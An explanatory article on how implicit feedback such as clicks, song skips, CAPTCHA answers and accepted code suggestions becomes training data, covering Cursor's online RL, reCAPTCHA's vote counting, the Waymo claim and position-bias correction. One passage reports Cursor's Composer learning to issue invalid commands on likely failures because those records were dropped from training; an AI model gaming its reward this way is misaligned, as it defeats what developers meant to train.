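# Clicks, CAPTCHA answers and viewing time as unplanned training signals for AI

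## What implicit feedback is and how behaviour becomes training data

Implicit feedback is behaviour that a computer system records while a person pursues some other aim, and that the system's operators treat as evidence about an item or an answer. For example, someone might open the third search result because they want to read that page, or skip a song because they want to hear a different one. Engineers can use records of these actions to train the software that ranks the next page of results or picks the next song. The user, the designer or both may never have intended this influence. Explicit feedback, by contrast, is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up.

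The two terms grew up in information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in large collections. Kelly and Teevan reviewed thirty papers from that field in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* and explained why implicit feedback is appealing. Rating things takes effort, and people often cannot see what they get for it, so ratings are hard to collect. A system can record reading time, saving, printing and selecting during ordinary use, with no extra effort from the user. Researchers generally expected these measures to be less accurate than ratings but hoped that having more data would make up for it. Developers of chatbots now reason the same way. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), for example, begins with the complaint that ratings and side-by-side comparisons make users interrupt what they are doing.

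### Models, labels and rewards

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls these numbers parameters and defines a model as the parameters plus the structure needed to make predictions. Training means adjusting the parameters.

The most familiar kind of training uses labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the answer the model learns to reproduce. In one of Google's illustrations, the input is a house's age and its number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the label is its price. The model predicts the label, a formula measures how far the prediction is from the actual label, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the gap. It then repeats this with more examples.

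Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of correct answers. The model produces an output, and the training program receives a reward, a number for how good that output was. The reward doesn't specify the best output, so the process has to try different outputs and make the high-scoring ones more likely. A label on a photograph might give the correct answer, "cat", while a reward for a joke might be 1 if the listener laughed and 0 if not, which doesn't show what a funnier joke would be. Much everyday behaviour is more like this reward than the label. For example, when a listener skips a song, the skip counts against that song but doesn't show which song the listener wanted.

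### Four cases on the line between implicit and explicit

*Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) distinguishes explicit from implicit feedback by purpose and awareness, two criteria that usually give the same result. People give explicit feedback through an interface built for judging, and they know that the system will treat their input as a judgement. Implicit feedback comes from people doing their own task, who may not know that anyone reads it as an assessment.

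They agree about a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. The button has no other function, and whoever presses it knows that. (Whether the person also knows that the press may end up in a training set is another matter, and the definition does not require it.)

Rephrased questions are harder to classify. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied logs of conversations with chatbots and counted rephrasing as one type of negative feedback, along with pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for something the answer left out. They call all of these implicit. A user who types that an answer is wrong is knowingly judging it, but the message still counts as implicit because the user is trying to get a better answer in that conversation, not to improve a future model.

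A CAPTCHA is a short test that a website sets to keep automated programs out, for instance by asking the visitor to pick the squares that show a traffic light. The visitor answers the question literally, as a paid annotator would, but does so to buy a ticket or log in. If the operator keeps the answer and attaches it to the image, as the reCAPTCHA service became known for doing, the deliberate answer incidentally becomes a label. It can be more exact than a star rating and still count as implicit feedback, because the visitor was trying to get into the site rather than label an image.

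A skipped song is implicit feedback on both tests and the hardest of the four to interpret. *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (2019) reports that listeners skip a quarter of all streamed songs within five seconds and hear only about half to the end. A skip may express dislike, but people also skip songs they like because they recently heard them somewhere else, according to *Why People Skip Music?* (Meggetto, Revie and colleagues, 2023).

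Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024), in *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, trained a song recommender on data from the internet radio service Pandora, where skips outnumbered thumbs-up by thirteen to four and thumbs-down by thirteen to one. The trained model represents each kind of feedback as a list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists runs from 1 (pointing the same way) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). Skips scored 0.82 with thumbs-down and 0.16 with thumbs-up, which suggests that, on average, a skip on Pandora behaves much like a mild thumbs-down. The measure is rough, though. On a smaller music dataset, thumbs-up and thumbs-down scored 0.39 with each other, which is odd if the numbers track liking and disliking cleanly. An average of 0.82 also doesn't establish what any single skip means.

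Some people also skip posts on purpose to steer the system. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many described swiping quickly past a post they disliked, or clicking on one they liked, to change what their feed showed them. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback. It fails both tests for implicitness, but a deliberate skip looks the same in the log as a skip by someone who was merely bored.

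### From one event to an updated model

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an unusually complete account of how Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses programmers' keystrokes to train new models. Cursor's Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or carries on typing.

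First the system has to record the suggestion together with the response to it. The response comes later than the suggestion and often through different software, so the two records have to be joined afterwards. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on learning from choices and their payoffs, warns that rewards may go missing or be attached to the wrong decision during this step.

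Developers also have to define what counts as a rejection, because ignoring a suggestion doesn't produce an event as pressing Tab does. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system built by the makers of RLinf, a reinforcement-learning framework. Its plugin reports a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds or makes some other edit. This rule also records a rejection when a programmer looks away for more than ten seconds to answer a colleague.

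Cut-offs like this have been used for a long time. Kelly and Teevan describe an experiment in which eight people spent six weeks reading and rating newsgroup articles while software timed them. Twenty seconds of reading was the most effective threshold for classing an article as interesting. It identified 30% of the interesting articles, and about three in ten of the articles it selected were not interesting.

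Next the record becomes a number. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion when it has better than a one-in-four chance and otherwise stay silent. The keystroke supplies only the fact of acceptance. That one acceptance should outweigh two rejections, and exactly cancel three, is the engineers' decision. (The reward in actual use is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account.)

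The update makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The method needs data from the current version of the model, because users' responses are evidence about the version that made the suggestions. Cursor therefore works quickly, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so even this short interval yields plenty of data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions per user barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and most of the gain came from interrupting people less, which is what a reward with a penalty for rejection should produce.

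*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) had already generalised this loop into four steps in a system called the Decision Service: explore, log, learn and deploy. To explore, the system sometimes shows something other than the option it currently rates highest, because otherwise the log would contain no evidence about the alternatives.

Seemingly routine data cleaning can change what a model learns. Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks by reading files and running commands. A new version of Composer can be released about every five hours if it passes a set of tests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they at first discarded any record in which the model had issued an invalid command. This meant the model was not penalised for invalid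 commands, and training pushed it towards issuing them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting such records as failures.

### Labels, rewards and filters

At Cursor, the user's response becomes a reward. Developers can also use it as a label, or as a filter to decide which data or model version to keep.

The Pandora recommender uses skips as labels. During training, the program hides a song that the listener liked, and the model has to score it above one that the listener did not like. For the disliked song, Mei and colleagues use a thumbs-down from the same station and day. If there isn't one, they use a skip from the same station and day, then a later thumbs-down or skip, and finally a random song. When they replaced these real negatives with random ones, accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points on the Pandora data and by 5.4 points on a Spotify dataset where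 the only negatives are skips. The Spotify result tests skips more directly, but the researchers also used skips there to decide which predictions were right, so a model could score higher by predicting skips better without predicting taste any better.

Behaviour can serve as a reward directly, as with Tab, or through a reward model, which predicts the reward a person would give and can then score outputs no person has seen. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tried the second approach for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta took five signals, including whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user reacted with a heart, and trained small models to predict whether a given reply would trigger each one. The user's behaviour provided the labels for training these predictors,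 and their scores could then serve as a reward for the chat model.

The thumbs-up predictor did not work well as a reward. Users tended to save their thumbs-up for the final concrete answer rather than give it to an early clarifying question, so the predictor scored long-winded replies above questions about what the user meant. Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictors were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* identifies two more general obstacles. The data contain no definite negatives, since a missing thumbs-up may mean a bad answer or a user who never presses the button, and the people who respond are not a random sample.

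Meta kept two of the predictors, which estimate whether a user will continue the chat and whether they will give a thumbs-up, and moved them to filtering. For each message in a large set of real user messages, the team picks the most suitable model from a pool, and that model writes several replies. A scoring model ranks the replies, with the two predictors adding to the score, and the best reply goes into the training set if it clears a threshold. The chat model then learns to imitate the selected replies. User behaviour has helped to select these replies, though no user wrote them and perhaps none saw them.

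Developers also use people's behaviour to choose between whole versions of a model. In an A/B test, they give random groups of users different versions of a system and compare how the groups behave. Meta typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one, and compared engagement over a week. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch had higher engagement. The team used the same kind of test to choose between two training algorithms. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the edit suggestions in Copilot, its coding assistant, and runs A/B tests on new models after offline testing and internal use. A person who closes the app early during such a test has a small influence on which model everyone else gets, even if their behaviour is never used to adjust a model's parameters.

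Some newer methods do not fit this division neatly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on users' follow-up messages without a reward model or preference labels. The model with access to the follow-up serves as the teacher for the version that answers without it. The follow-up provides context that the model can use to work out a better answer, rather than a score or a finished answer.

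### Why a log does not prove training

Companies do not necessarily train models on all the behaviour they log. Meta had too much daily traffic to use all of it. The team first removed material for privacy and safety reasons, then discarded near-duplicates, then capped any one character at 3% of the conversations. Of the five signals, the heart, the thumbs-down and the written comment were logged but used only in an experiment.

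A system can also respond to behaviour without being trained on it. About a third of the Pandora users in the study by Mei and colleagues skipped songs but never gave a thumbs-up. The researchers left these listeners out of the training set because there was no liked song to predict. The finished model still accepts their skips as input and adapts its recommendations to them, so each skip can change what plays next without changing the model's parameters.

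The two cases look alike from the outside. Spotify tells listeners that searching, listening, skipping and saving shape a "taste profile" that its recommendation algorithms use. That description fits a fixed model that takes skips as input, a model that trains on skips, or a combination. A listener who notices the recommendations shift after a run of skips has good evidence that some part of the system used the skips, but very little evidence about whether any parameter changed. Settling that requires an account of the training that names the signal and the step at which it enters, as Cursor's does for Tab. A general statement that a company may use activity data to improve its services isn't enough, because it covers bug fixes and A/B tests as well as training.

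## How CAPTCHA answers became labels

In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues explained how their system used people's answers to a security test to transcribe old books and newspapers. They estimated that people were typing more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, at a few seconds each, and that this effort was otherwise wasted.

Libraries and companies were meanwhile scanning books in bulk. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns page images into searchable text, but on older pages with faded ink it failed on about 20% of words. Two people who type the same page independently and then resolve any differences between their versions can get more than 99% of words right, but this was too expensive for most documents.

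Giving the job to people solving CAPTCHAs was difficult because a CAPTCHA has to check the visitor's answer, and the system doesn't have answers for the words most worth asking about.

### Pairing a doubtful word with a known one

Two different OCR programs first read the same scanned page. The system lines up their outputs and compares them with each other and with an English dictionary. If the programs read a word differently, or the word isn't in the dictionary, the system marks it as suspicious. At least one program had misread about 96% of the suspicious words, while both programs had correctly read 99.74% of the others.

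The system then puts each suspicious word in an image next to a control word, whose answer it already has. It distorts both words and shows them in random order, and the visitor has to type both. In the researchers' example, the unknown word is "morning" and the control word is "overlooks". Someone who types "overlooks" correctly is probably a person who is trying, so the system records their answer for the other word as a plausible guess.

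The control word tests the visitor, but a careful visitor can still misread a blurred word. The system therefore shows each suspicious word to several people, distorted differently each time.

Control words also had to keep automated programs out. The system chose them from more than 100,000 words that both OCR programs had failed to read. It used common and rare words equally often, so "today" appeared no more often than "abridged", and a program guessing at random would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts.

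### Counting the votes

Each person's answer counts as one vote and each OCR program's reading as half a vote. A reading needs at least 2.5 votes to enter the digital text.

Suppose the printed word is "modern". One program reads it correctly, while the other runs the *r* and *n* together and reads "modem". Both are English words, but the programs disagree, so the word goes out to visitors. Here is how the votes might go with three people who all typed their control words correctly:

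| | Votes for "modern" | Votes for "modem" |
|---|---|---|
| The two programs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First person types "modern" | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second person types "modem" | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Third person types "modern" | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The third answer determines the reading. If the second person had also typed "modern", two people would have been enough, since 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. If neither program had read the word correctly, two matching answers would have totaled only 2, and the system would have needed a third. When the first three people agree with each other but with neither program, the word also becomes a control word, and the system uses their answer to test later visitors.

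Some words are illegible even to people. A visitor can press a button to get a new pair of words. If six people reject a word before the system has accepted a reading of it, the system discards the word.

One person can't settle a word alone, because one person and both programs together make only 2 votes. Two people can settle it only if at least one program gave the same reading. Von Ahn and colleagues found that two answers were enough for 67.87% of words, while 17.86% took three and 4.06% took six or more (including discarded words). So for about two thirds of the words, visitors confirmed a reading that a program had already produced. For the other third, people disagreed with each other or read something that neither program had. The exact weights made little difference to accuracy, as long as a person counted for more than a program.

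### How well it worked

To measure accuracy, the researchers randomly sampled 50 articles from five different years of the *New York Times* archive between 1860 and 1970, and had two professionals transcribe them. A word counted as an error if any letter was wrong. reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of the 24,080 words right, with 216 errors, while a standard OCR program got 83.5% right, with 3,976 errors.

The 99.1% accuracy is for the whole system, including the OCR programs and a final step that corrects predictable typing mistakes. Visitors never saw most of the words. In books, the system marked about a quarter of words as suspicious and sent those to visitors. If the share was similar in these articles, visitors received about 6,000 words. Even if all 216 errors were among them, about 96% of those words were correct. The real figure was probably higher, because the most common errors came from the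 OCR programs splitting the text into words incorrectly or missing words, and visitors could not correct words they were never shown.

The professionals did only slightly better, with 189 errors in their original transcripts. The researchers rechecked those transcripts wherever they differed from reCAPTCHA's output. They would have missed any word that reCAPTCHA and the professionals got wrong in the same way, so the true error rate may be a little higher than reported.

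In reCAPTCHA's first year, people solved more than 1.2 billion of its CAPTCHAs and deciphered over 440 million suspicious words, or about 2.7 CAPTCHAs per word. Von Ahn and colleagues estimated that this was equivalent to 17,600 books, assuming 100,000 words in a book and a quarter of them suspicious. By then, more than 40,000 websites used reCAPTCHA and the rate had passed 4 million words a day. Typing the same books in full, without OCR, would have taken more than 1,500 people working 40 hours a week.

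The transcriptions were a by-product of a test that websites would have imposed anyway, and they took visitors no extra time. The researchers timed two groups of 1,000 people and found that an ordinary seven-letter CAPTCHA took 13.51 seconds on average and a reCAPTCHA took 13.06, a difference that could be due to chance. Two English words are about as quick to type as seven random letters.

### Transcriptions and labels

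The 2008 system puts the winning word into the digital copy of the book, which doesn't require training a model. But developers can train an OCR program on pictures of words paired with their correct spellings, so the same answer could later serve as a label.

Descriptions of reCAPTCHA often don't distinguish between training OCR software on the answers and inserting them where the software had failed. When Google bought the company in September 2009, von Ahn and Cathcart (2009) wrote in *Teaching computers to read* that "crowds teach computers" to read scanned text by typing the words. They also described a better process for converting scanned pages into plain text for Google Books and Google News Archive Search. This could refer to either use.

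Von Ahn and colleagues had also pointed out that attackers might improve OCR by accident. About 4% of the words in reCAPTCHA's scanned books were of the kind it used as controls, and OCR programs failed on all of these words. A program that could read a fraction *p* of the puzzles could therefore raise OCR accuracy by 0.04*p*. For example, a spammer's program that solved half of the puzzles could raise accuracy by two percentage points.

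Their paper ended by suggesting that a similar method could tag large numbers of images. Google soon began to put photographs in its CAPTCHAs.

### House numbers

In March 2012, people began finding photographed house numbers and street names in their CAPTCHAs. The photographs came from Street View, Google's collection of street-level pictures, and according to Softpedia's *Google is experimenting with human-powered street address discovery* (2012), they showed text that Google's algorithms couldn't read. A report carried by the news aggregator MacSurfer described a puzzle with one piece of distorted text and one photographed number, which looks like the old pairing of a control word with an unknown one. In a statement quoted in that report, Google called this an experiment and said it often extracted street names and traffic signs from Street View to improve Google Maps.

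Google later stated outright, on a product page from around 2017 titled *Easy on humans*, that when people verified Street View text in CAPTCHAs, it used the information to make Maps "more precise and complete".

The best account of Google's software for reading house numbers is *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013). The model it describes takes a photograph and predicts how many digits the number has and what each digit is. Training it required a label, the correct number, for every photograph. The paper gives a source other than CAPTCHA answers for these labels, even though the researchers belonged to Google's Street View and reCAPTCHA teams and were well placed to use those answers.

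Google had tens of millions of these labels from an existing indexing system in which human operators typed in the street numbers they saw. The researchers thank an operations team in India for the labelling. That team did it as a job, though CAPTCHA answers may also have been included in the data. Google could use an answer to a house-number CAPTCHA without training anything, by putting the number straight on the map, as the earlier system put a word straight into a book.

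The model got every digit right in 91% of the numbers in this collection. It also gave each reading a confidence score, so Google could discard the doubtful ones. Keeping only the 89% with the highest scores raised accuracy to 98%, about the level of human operators. Google had by then used the system to extract close to 100 million street numbers, which left much less for CAPTCHA solvers to do.

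Goodfellow and colleagues then tried a similar model on reCAPTCHA's own distorted text. They trained it on millions of CAPTCHA images and tested it on 100,000, all from the hardest category. It transcribed 99.8% of them correctly. This model probably didn't need visitors' answers either, because the researchers describe the text as synthetic, and software that generates a picture of a word already has the label.

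Google publicised the research in April 2014. In *Street View and reCAPTCHA technology*, the company reassured website owners that reCAPTCHA already depended much less on distorted text. The reCAPTCHA team had been losing ground to OCR for years. In a 2017 talk, published in LDV's *reCaptcha Fights Spam And Sparked The Burger vs. Sandwich Debate*, a team member explained that the team had to make the distortions harder and harder as OCR improved.

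### Picture grids

*Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) announced a new version of reCAPTCHA in December 2014. Visitors would tick a box to say they were not robots, and would get a puzzle only if the system could not confidently classify them as human. In some of the new puzzles, visitors had to select all the photographs of, for example, cats or turkeys. Shet, reCAPTCHA's product manager, compared this to the classic computer-vision problem of image labelling, but the advantage he gave was that tapping photographs is easier on a phone than typing distorted text.

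A grid of photographs could collect labels much as the pair of words did. Photographs with known answers would test the visitor, and the visitor's clicks on the others would count as votes. Shet didn't say whether Google's grids worked this way, how many people had to agree, or what happened to their answers.

On its *Easy on humans* page, however, Google openly told website owners that every solved CAPTCHA helped to "digitize text, annotate images, and build machine learning datasets". Under the slogan "Stop a bot. Build a bot.", it said that it compiled images labelled by people into datasets that could train machine learning systems, and that research communities benefited. It did not name any dataset or any model trained on one.

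### Did clicking on traffic lights train Waymo's cars?

Many people noticed that their puzzles were full of traffic lights, buses and crosswalks, and concluded that they were training self-driving cars. TechRadar's *Captcha if you can* told readers that when they identified street signs they were "playing a very small role" in piloting a future driverless car. People usually suspect that the cars are Waymo's, which, like Google, belongs to Alphabet.

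The claim is true only if developers of driving software needed labels for pictures like these, Google stored visitors' clicks as labels, and Waymo received those labels.

The developers clearly needed labelled pictures of streets, but they may not have needed these labels. A driving system has to determine exactly where a traffic light is, which lane it governs and whether it is red. A click on a square of a CAPTCHA grid shows only that part of a traffic light is in that square. A developer could still use such rough labels to teach a model what traffic lights look like, or to check a model trained on better ones.

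The subject of the pictures is also weak evidence. Google owned a huge collection of street photographs, and its 2012 statement shows that it was already extracting traffic signs from them for Maps. We would expect puzzles about street scenes if the answers were going to Maps, or if Google was just using the photographs it had.

The *Easy on humans* page is good evidence that Google stored some answers as labels, since a company has little reason to falsely claim to use its visitors' time this way. But the page covers distorted text, Street View text and images together, and it doesn't establish that clicks on traffic lights in particular became labels.

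In 2021 a Google spokesperson denied that reCAPTCHA answers trained self-driving cars and said that they only improved Google Maps. In 2024 the company told The Register, a technology news site, that the images in reCAPTCHA version 2, which has the picture grids, were pre-labelled. The two statements are hard to reconcile if they describe the same period, because a click adds little to a map when Google already has the label. Perhaps Google stopped using the answers at some point, or perhaps the spokesperson meant the older Street View puzzles.

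The term "pre-labelled" also doesn't specify who did the labelling. In the 2008 system, a word that neither OCR program could read became a control word once three visitors had agreed on it. Everyone who saw it after that saw a pre-labelled image, but the label had come from earlier visitors. Google may have labelled its grid photographs differently, such as with its own software or hired annotators. To settle the question, Google would have to explain where the labels came from and when.

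The evidence that Waymo received any labels is much weaker. The journalist Mark Healy asked Waymo, which declined to confirm the story and said only that it used many methods of labelling. An outside engineer at a luxury car brand told Healy that the story "absolutely makes sense" given Google's history with OCR. Michael Cutter, a computer-vision specialist at an agricultural technology company, was confident that Google used the data somehow, reasoning that training data is too valuable to waste. Another vision engineer pointed Healy to DNNresearch, a company that Google bought in 2013. According to Healy, its algorithms learned so well from data they generated themselves that they hardly needed people to confirm anything.

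These are opinions about what a sensible company would do, from people who gave no sign of having seen the data transferred. Cutter guessed more specifically that Google used the clicks to double-check its classifiers, the models that identify what is in a picture. In that case, the clicks would have tested the models, and nobody would have had to train a car on them.

The popular claim rests on motive and opportunity, and the 2021 denial contradicts it. A denial from an interested company isn't conclusive, and Google and Waymo could have shared data without announcing it. But nobody has produced a document, a dataset or a named employee to show that they did. There are good grounds for thinking that Google wanted labels from CAPTCHAs around 2017, but the claim about Waymo is still a guess.

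### Watching the visitor instead

Google no longer advertises reCAPTCHA as a source of labels. Its help page, *About reCAPTCHA*, now describes only protection from spam and abuse. Google Cloud's current product page, *reCAPTCHA*, states that the company uses the data it gathers only for reCAPTCHA's operation and security, and not for personalised advertising. Taken literally, this rules out using the data for Maps or self-driving cars. However, the statement describes the service today, so it doesn't show what happened to answers from ten years ago.

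Most visitors no longer give an answer that could label a picture. As early as 2013, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the distorted text served increasingly "as a medium to capture user engagements", meaning that how a person dealt with the puzzle had become part of the test. In one week in late 2014, more than 60% of WordPress's reCAPTCHA traffic got the new checkbox version, according to Shet, and most people who ticked the box saw no puzzle. Since 2020 the service has worked mainly in the background, analysing behaviour and giving each visitor a risk score.

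The behaviour can still help to build a model. Google Cloud reports that it draws on data from billions of users and devices, and that the insights from this data "power our detection models". It is unclear from this wording whether Google trains the models on each visit or only uses them to score it. If Google trains on these visits, ordinary browsing helps train software to recognise human visitors, and this would count as part of reCAPTCHA's operation and security.

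## What a click shows and how its bias is corrected

Someone who solves a picture CAPTCHA has to judge every square, so leaving a square unselected is also an answer. Someone who clicks the second search result, by contrast, has usually read a few titles and snippets and picked the most promising, and may never have looked at the eighth result. The click is evidence that the second result seemed better than the others this person read. It doesn't show that the result was good, and it is no evidence about results the person never saw.

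People tend to click what they see first, whatever its quality. Researchers call this position bias. If engineers treat every click as approval and every missing click as rejection, they will train a ranking program largely to repeat the order it already uses.

### Watching people choose

Joachims, Granka and colleagues recorded the eye movements of Cornell University students searching Google to find out what people read before they click (*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, 2007). Each student had to find the same ten things, such as the tallest mountain in New York and the homepage of a statistician called Michael Jordan. The article extends work that members of the group published in 2004 and 2005.

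In the first phase, the researchers got usable eye recordings from 29 students, who all saw Google's results in the normal order. In the second phase, they got usable recordings from 16 students, each randomly assigned to one of three versions of the results page: Google's own order, the same order with the top two results swapped, or all the results in reverse. When the researchers asked afterwards, no student had suspected any manipulation.

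Judges who had not taken part in the searches then ranked the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked. They saw the results in random order, so Google's ranking could not influence them. When two judges each had a preference between two results, they agreed 89.5% of the time in the first phase.

The students mostly read from the top down, and looked much less at results below about the sixth, where they had to scroll. They looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more often. Perhaps the first result really was better, or perhaps the students trusted Google to put the best one on top.

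The second phase helps separate these explanations. The table counts results pages where a student clicked exactly one of the top two results and the judges preferred one of those two to the other.

| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's own | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
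| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

If position made no difference, the better result would win equally often in either place. Across both versions, it won 34 times out of 36 when it was on top and only 9 times out of 24 when it was second. These are small numbers from a few students at one university, but the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Joachims and colleagues call the effect trust bias.

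The quality of the results also affected which ones the students clicked. With the results reversed, the average position of a clicked result moved down the page from 2.66 to 4.03, so the students were looking for better results lower down. This only partly made up for the bad order, as the average clicked result worsened from 2.10 to 2.45 on the judges' scale, where 1 is the best result on the page. A click on a page with a poor ranking therefore tends to go to a worse result than a click on a page with a good one.

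### Reading clicks as comparisons

One way to correct this bias is to treat clicks as comparisons. Suppose someone clicks the first, third and fifth results. They probably read the second before clicking the third, since students who clicked a third result had already looked at the second 83% of the time. So we can infer that they preferred the third result to the second, and the fifth to both the second and the fourth. We can't infer much about the sixth, which they may not have seen.

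In the first phase, Joachims and colleagues found that inferences of this kind matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results. It was 78.2% when the judges rated the web pages themselves, and 83.1% when they rated the titles and snippets from the same searches. People choose a result before reading the page, so a misleading snippet can lead them to click on a page that doesn't deserve it.

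A search without clicks can also be informative. Someone might search for "oed", click nothing, and then search for "oxford english dictionary" and click a result. That result is probably a good answer to "oed" too, even if the page never uses the abbreviation. When students abandoned a search like this, the result they eventually clicked was better than the top result of the abandoned search about 85% of the time. About 40% of the searches in the second phase got no clicks.

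Comparisons within one page have a serious drawback as training data, though, because they always favour a lower result over a higher one. They come from people skipping a result and clicking one below it, so a click on the top result produces no comparison. A ranking program could satisfy every comparison by reversing the current order, and programs trained only on such comparisons tend to do this unless engineers prevent it.

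### Correcting for the chance that anyone looked

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, worked out a correction that can also use clicks at the top. They start from the examination model, a simple account of how clicks come about:

chance of a click = chance that the user looks at the result × chance that the user judges it relevant after looking

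The model assumes that the chance of someone looking at a result depends only on the result's position. If we know how often people look at each position, we can correct for position by dividing each result's click rate by that frequency.

For example, suppose a result at rank 1 gets 90 clicks per 1,000 showings, and a result at rank 5 gets 40. The first result seems more than twice as good. But if people look at rank 1 90% of the time and at rank 5 only 20% of the time, then about 900 people looked at the first result and about 200 looked at the fifth:

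| | Clicks per 1,000 showings | People who looked | Clicks per person who looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result at rank 1 | 90 | 900 | 90 / 900 = 0.10 |
| Result at rank 5 | 40 | 200 | 40 / 200 = 0.20 |

The lower result is the better one. People who saw it were twice as likely to click it.

We can get the same answer by giving each click a weight. Let *p* be the chance that someone looks at a given position and *q* the chance that they click after looking. In *N* showings we expect *Npq* clicks. If we count each click as 1/*p* clicks, the expected total is

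*Npq* × 1/*p* = *Nq*,

which is the number of clicks we would expect if everyone had looked. In the example, each click at rank 1 counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each click at rank 5 counts as 5. The weighted totals are 100 and 200. Statisticians call the chance of making an observation its propensity, so this method is known as inverse propensity weighting. They originally developed it to estimate causes and effects from data that did not come from an experiment.

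Averages like 0.10 and 0.20 require many showings of the same result for the same query. That is unrealistic for unusual queries, or when people search their own files. Joachims and colleagues therefore apply the weights to individual clicks during training. For each possible way of ranking the results, they compute

the sum, over all recorded clicks, of (the result's position in the new ranking) / (the chance that someone looked at its old position),

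and train the program to make this sum as small as possible. Moving a result down one place adds 5 to the sum for each click it got at rank 5, but only 1.11 for each click it got at rank 1. The sum has no terms for results that nobody clicked, so engineers don't have to decide whether a missing click meant dislike or inattention. Cursor's engineers, by contrast, had to decide how much to penalise a suggestion that the programmer did not accept.

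The method also tolerates some careless clicking. Suppose people who look at a result click it with chance *a* if it is relevant and with a smaller chance *b* if it isn't. This amounts to a background rate *b* for every result, plus an extra *a* − *b* for the relevant ones. In expectation, the background clicks add *b* times the sum of the positions. For ten results this sum is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, however we order them. Careless clicks therefore add the same amount to every ranking's expected sum, and the ranking with the smallest expected sum is still the one that puts relevant results highest.

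### Finding out how often people look

A search company can estimate how a result's position affects whether users look at it, without tracking their eyes, by moving results around. Joachims and colleagues propose swapping the top result with a lower one in a small share of searches and comparing how often people click the same result in each position. Since only the position changes, under the examination model any difference in the click rate must come from how often people look there.

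Suppose the company moves the top result in our example to rank 5, and its clicks fall from 90 per 1,000 showings to 20. People must look at rank 5 about 22% as often as at rank 1 (20/90). The experiment gives only this ratio, not the actual rates of 90% and 20%, but the ratio is enough to compare results. If we set the rate for rank 1 to 100% and the rate for rank 5 to 22%, the corrected values become 0.09 and 0.18, and the lower result is still twice as good.

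The researchers tried this on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the top 21. They estimated that people looked at the least-viewed of these positions about 12% as often as the first. They then trained a ranking program on about 7,200 clicks from 21 days of ordinary use. In a live comparison, the program did significantly better than the engine's existing hand-tuned ranking.

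They also ran simulations, where they could control the bias and knew the right answers. They took search results that people had already rated for relevance and generated artificial clicks, assuming that the chance of a user looking at a result fell from 100% at rank 1 to 10% at rank 10. About a third of the clicks went to irrelevant results. With more clicks, the corrected program came close to one trained on the complete human ratings. The uncorrected program hardly improved, because the additional clicks had the same bias as the earlier ones. More data averages out random errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias. This is a problem for the hope, which Kelly and Teevan found in early research on implicit feedback, that a large quantity of data would make up for its lower accuracy.

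### Where the correction fails

Weighting can't help a result that users have no chance of seeing, because there are no clicks to weight, however good the result is. The program can still learn about such a page from clicks on similar pages, but the errors are no longer guaranteed to average out.

Positions that people rarely look at make the correction unreliable, even when the chance of a look isn't zero. If one person in a hundred looks at a position, a single click there counts as 100 clicks, and an accidental one can outweigh a lot of good evidence. In the simulations with little data, the uncorrected program did better than the corrected one. The usual remedy is to limit the weights by raising any viewing rate below a set minimum to that minimum. This brings back some of the bias but makes the results steadier.

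Joachims and colleagues found that it is safer to estimate the rates too high than too low. In our example, if engineers put the rate for rank 5 at 40% when it is 20%, the lower result's corrected value falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the same as the result at rank 1. If they put it at 5%, each click counts as 20 and the value rises to 0.80, four times the correct value.

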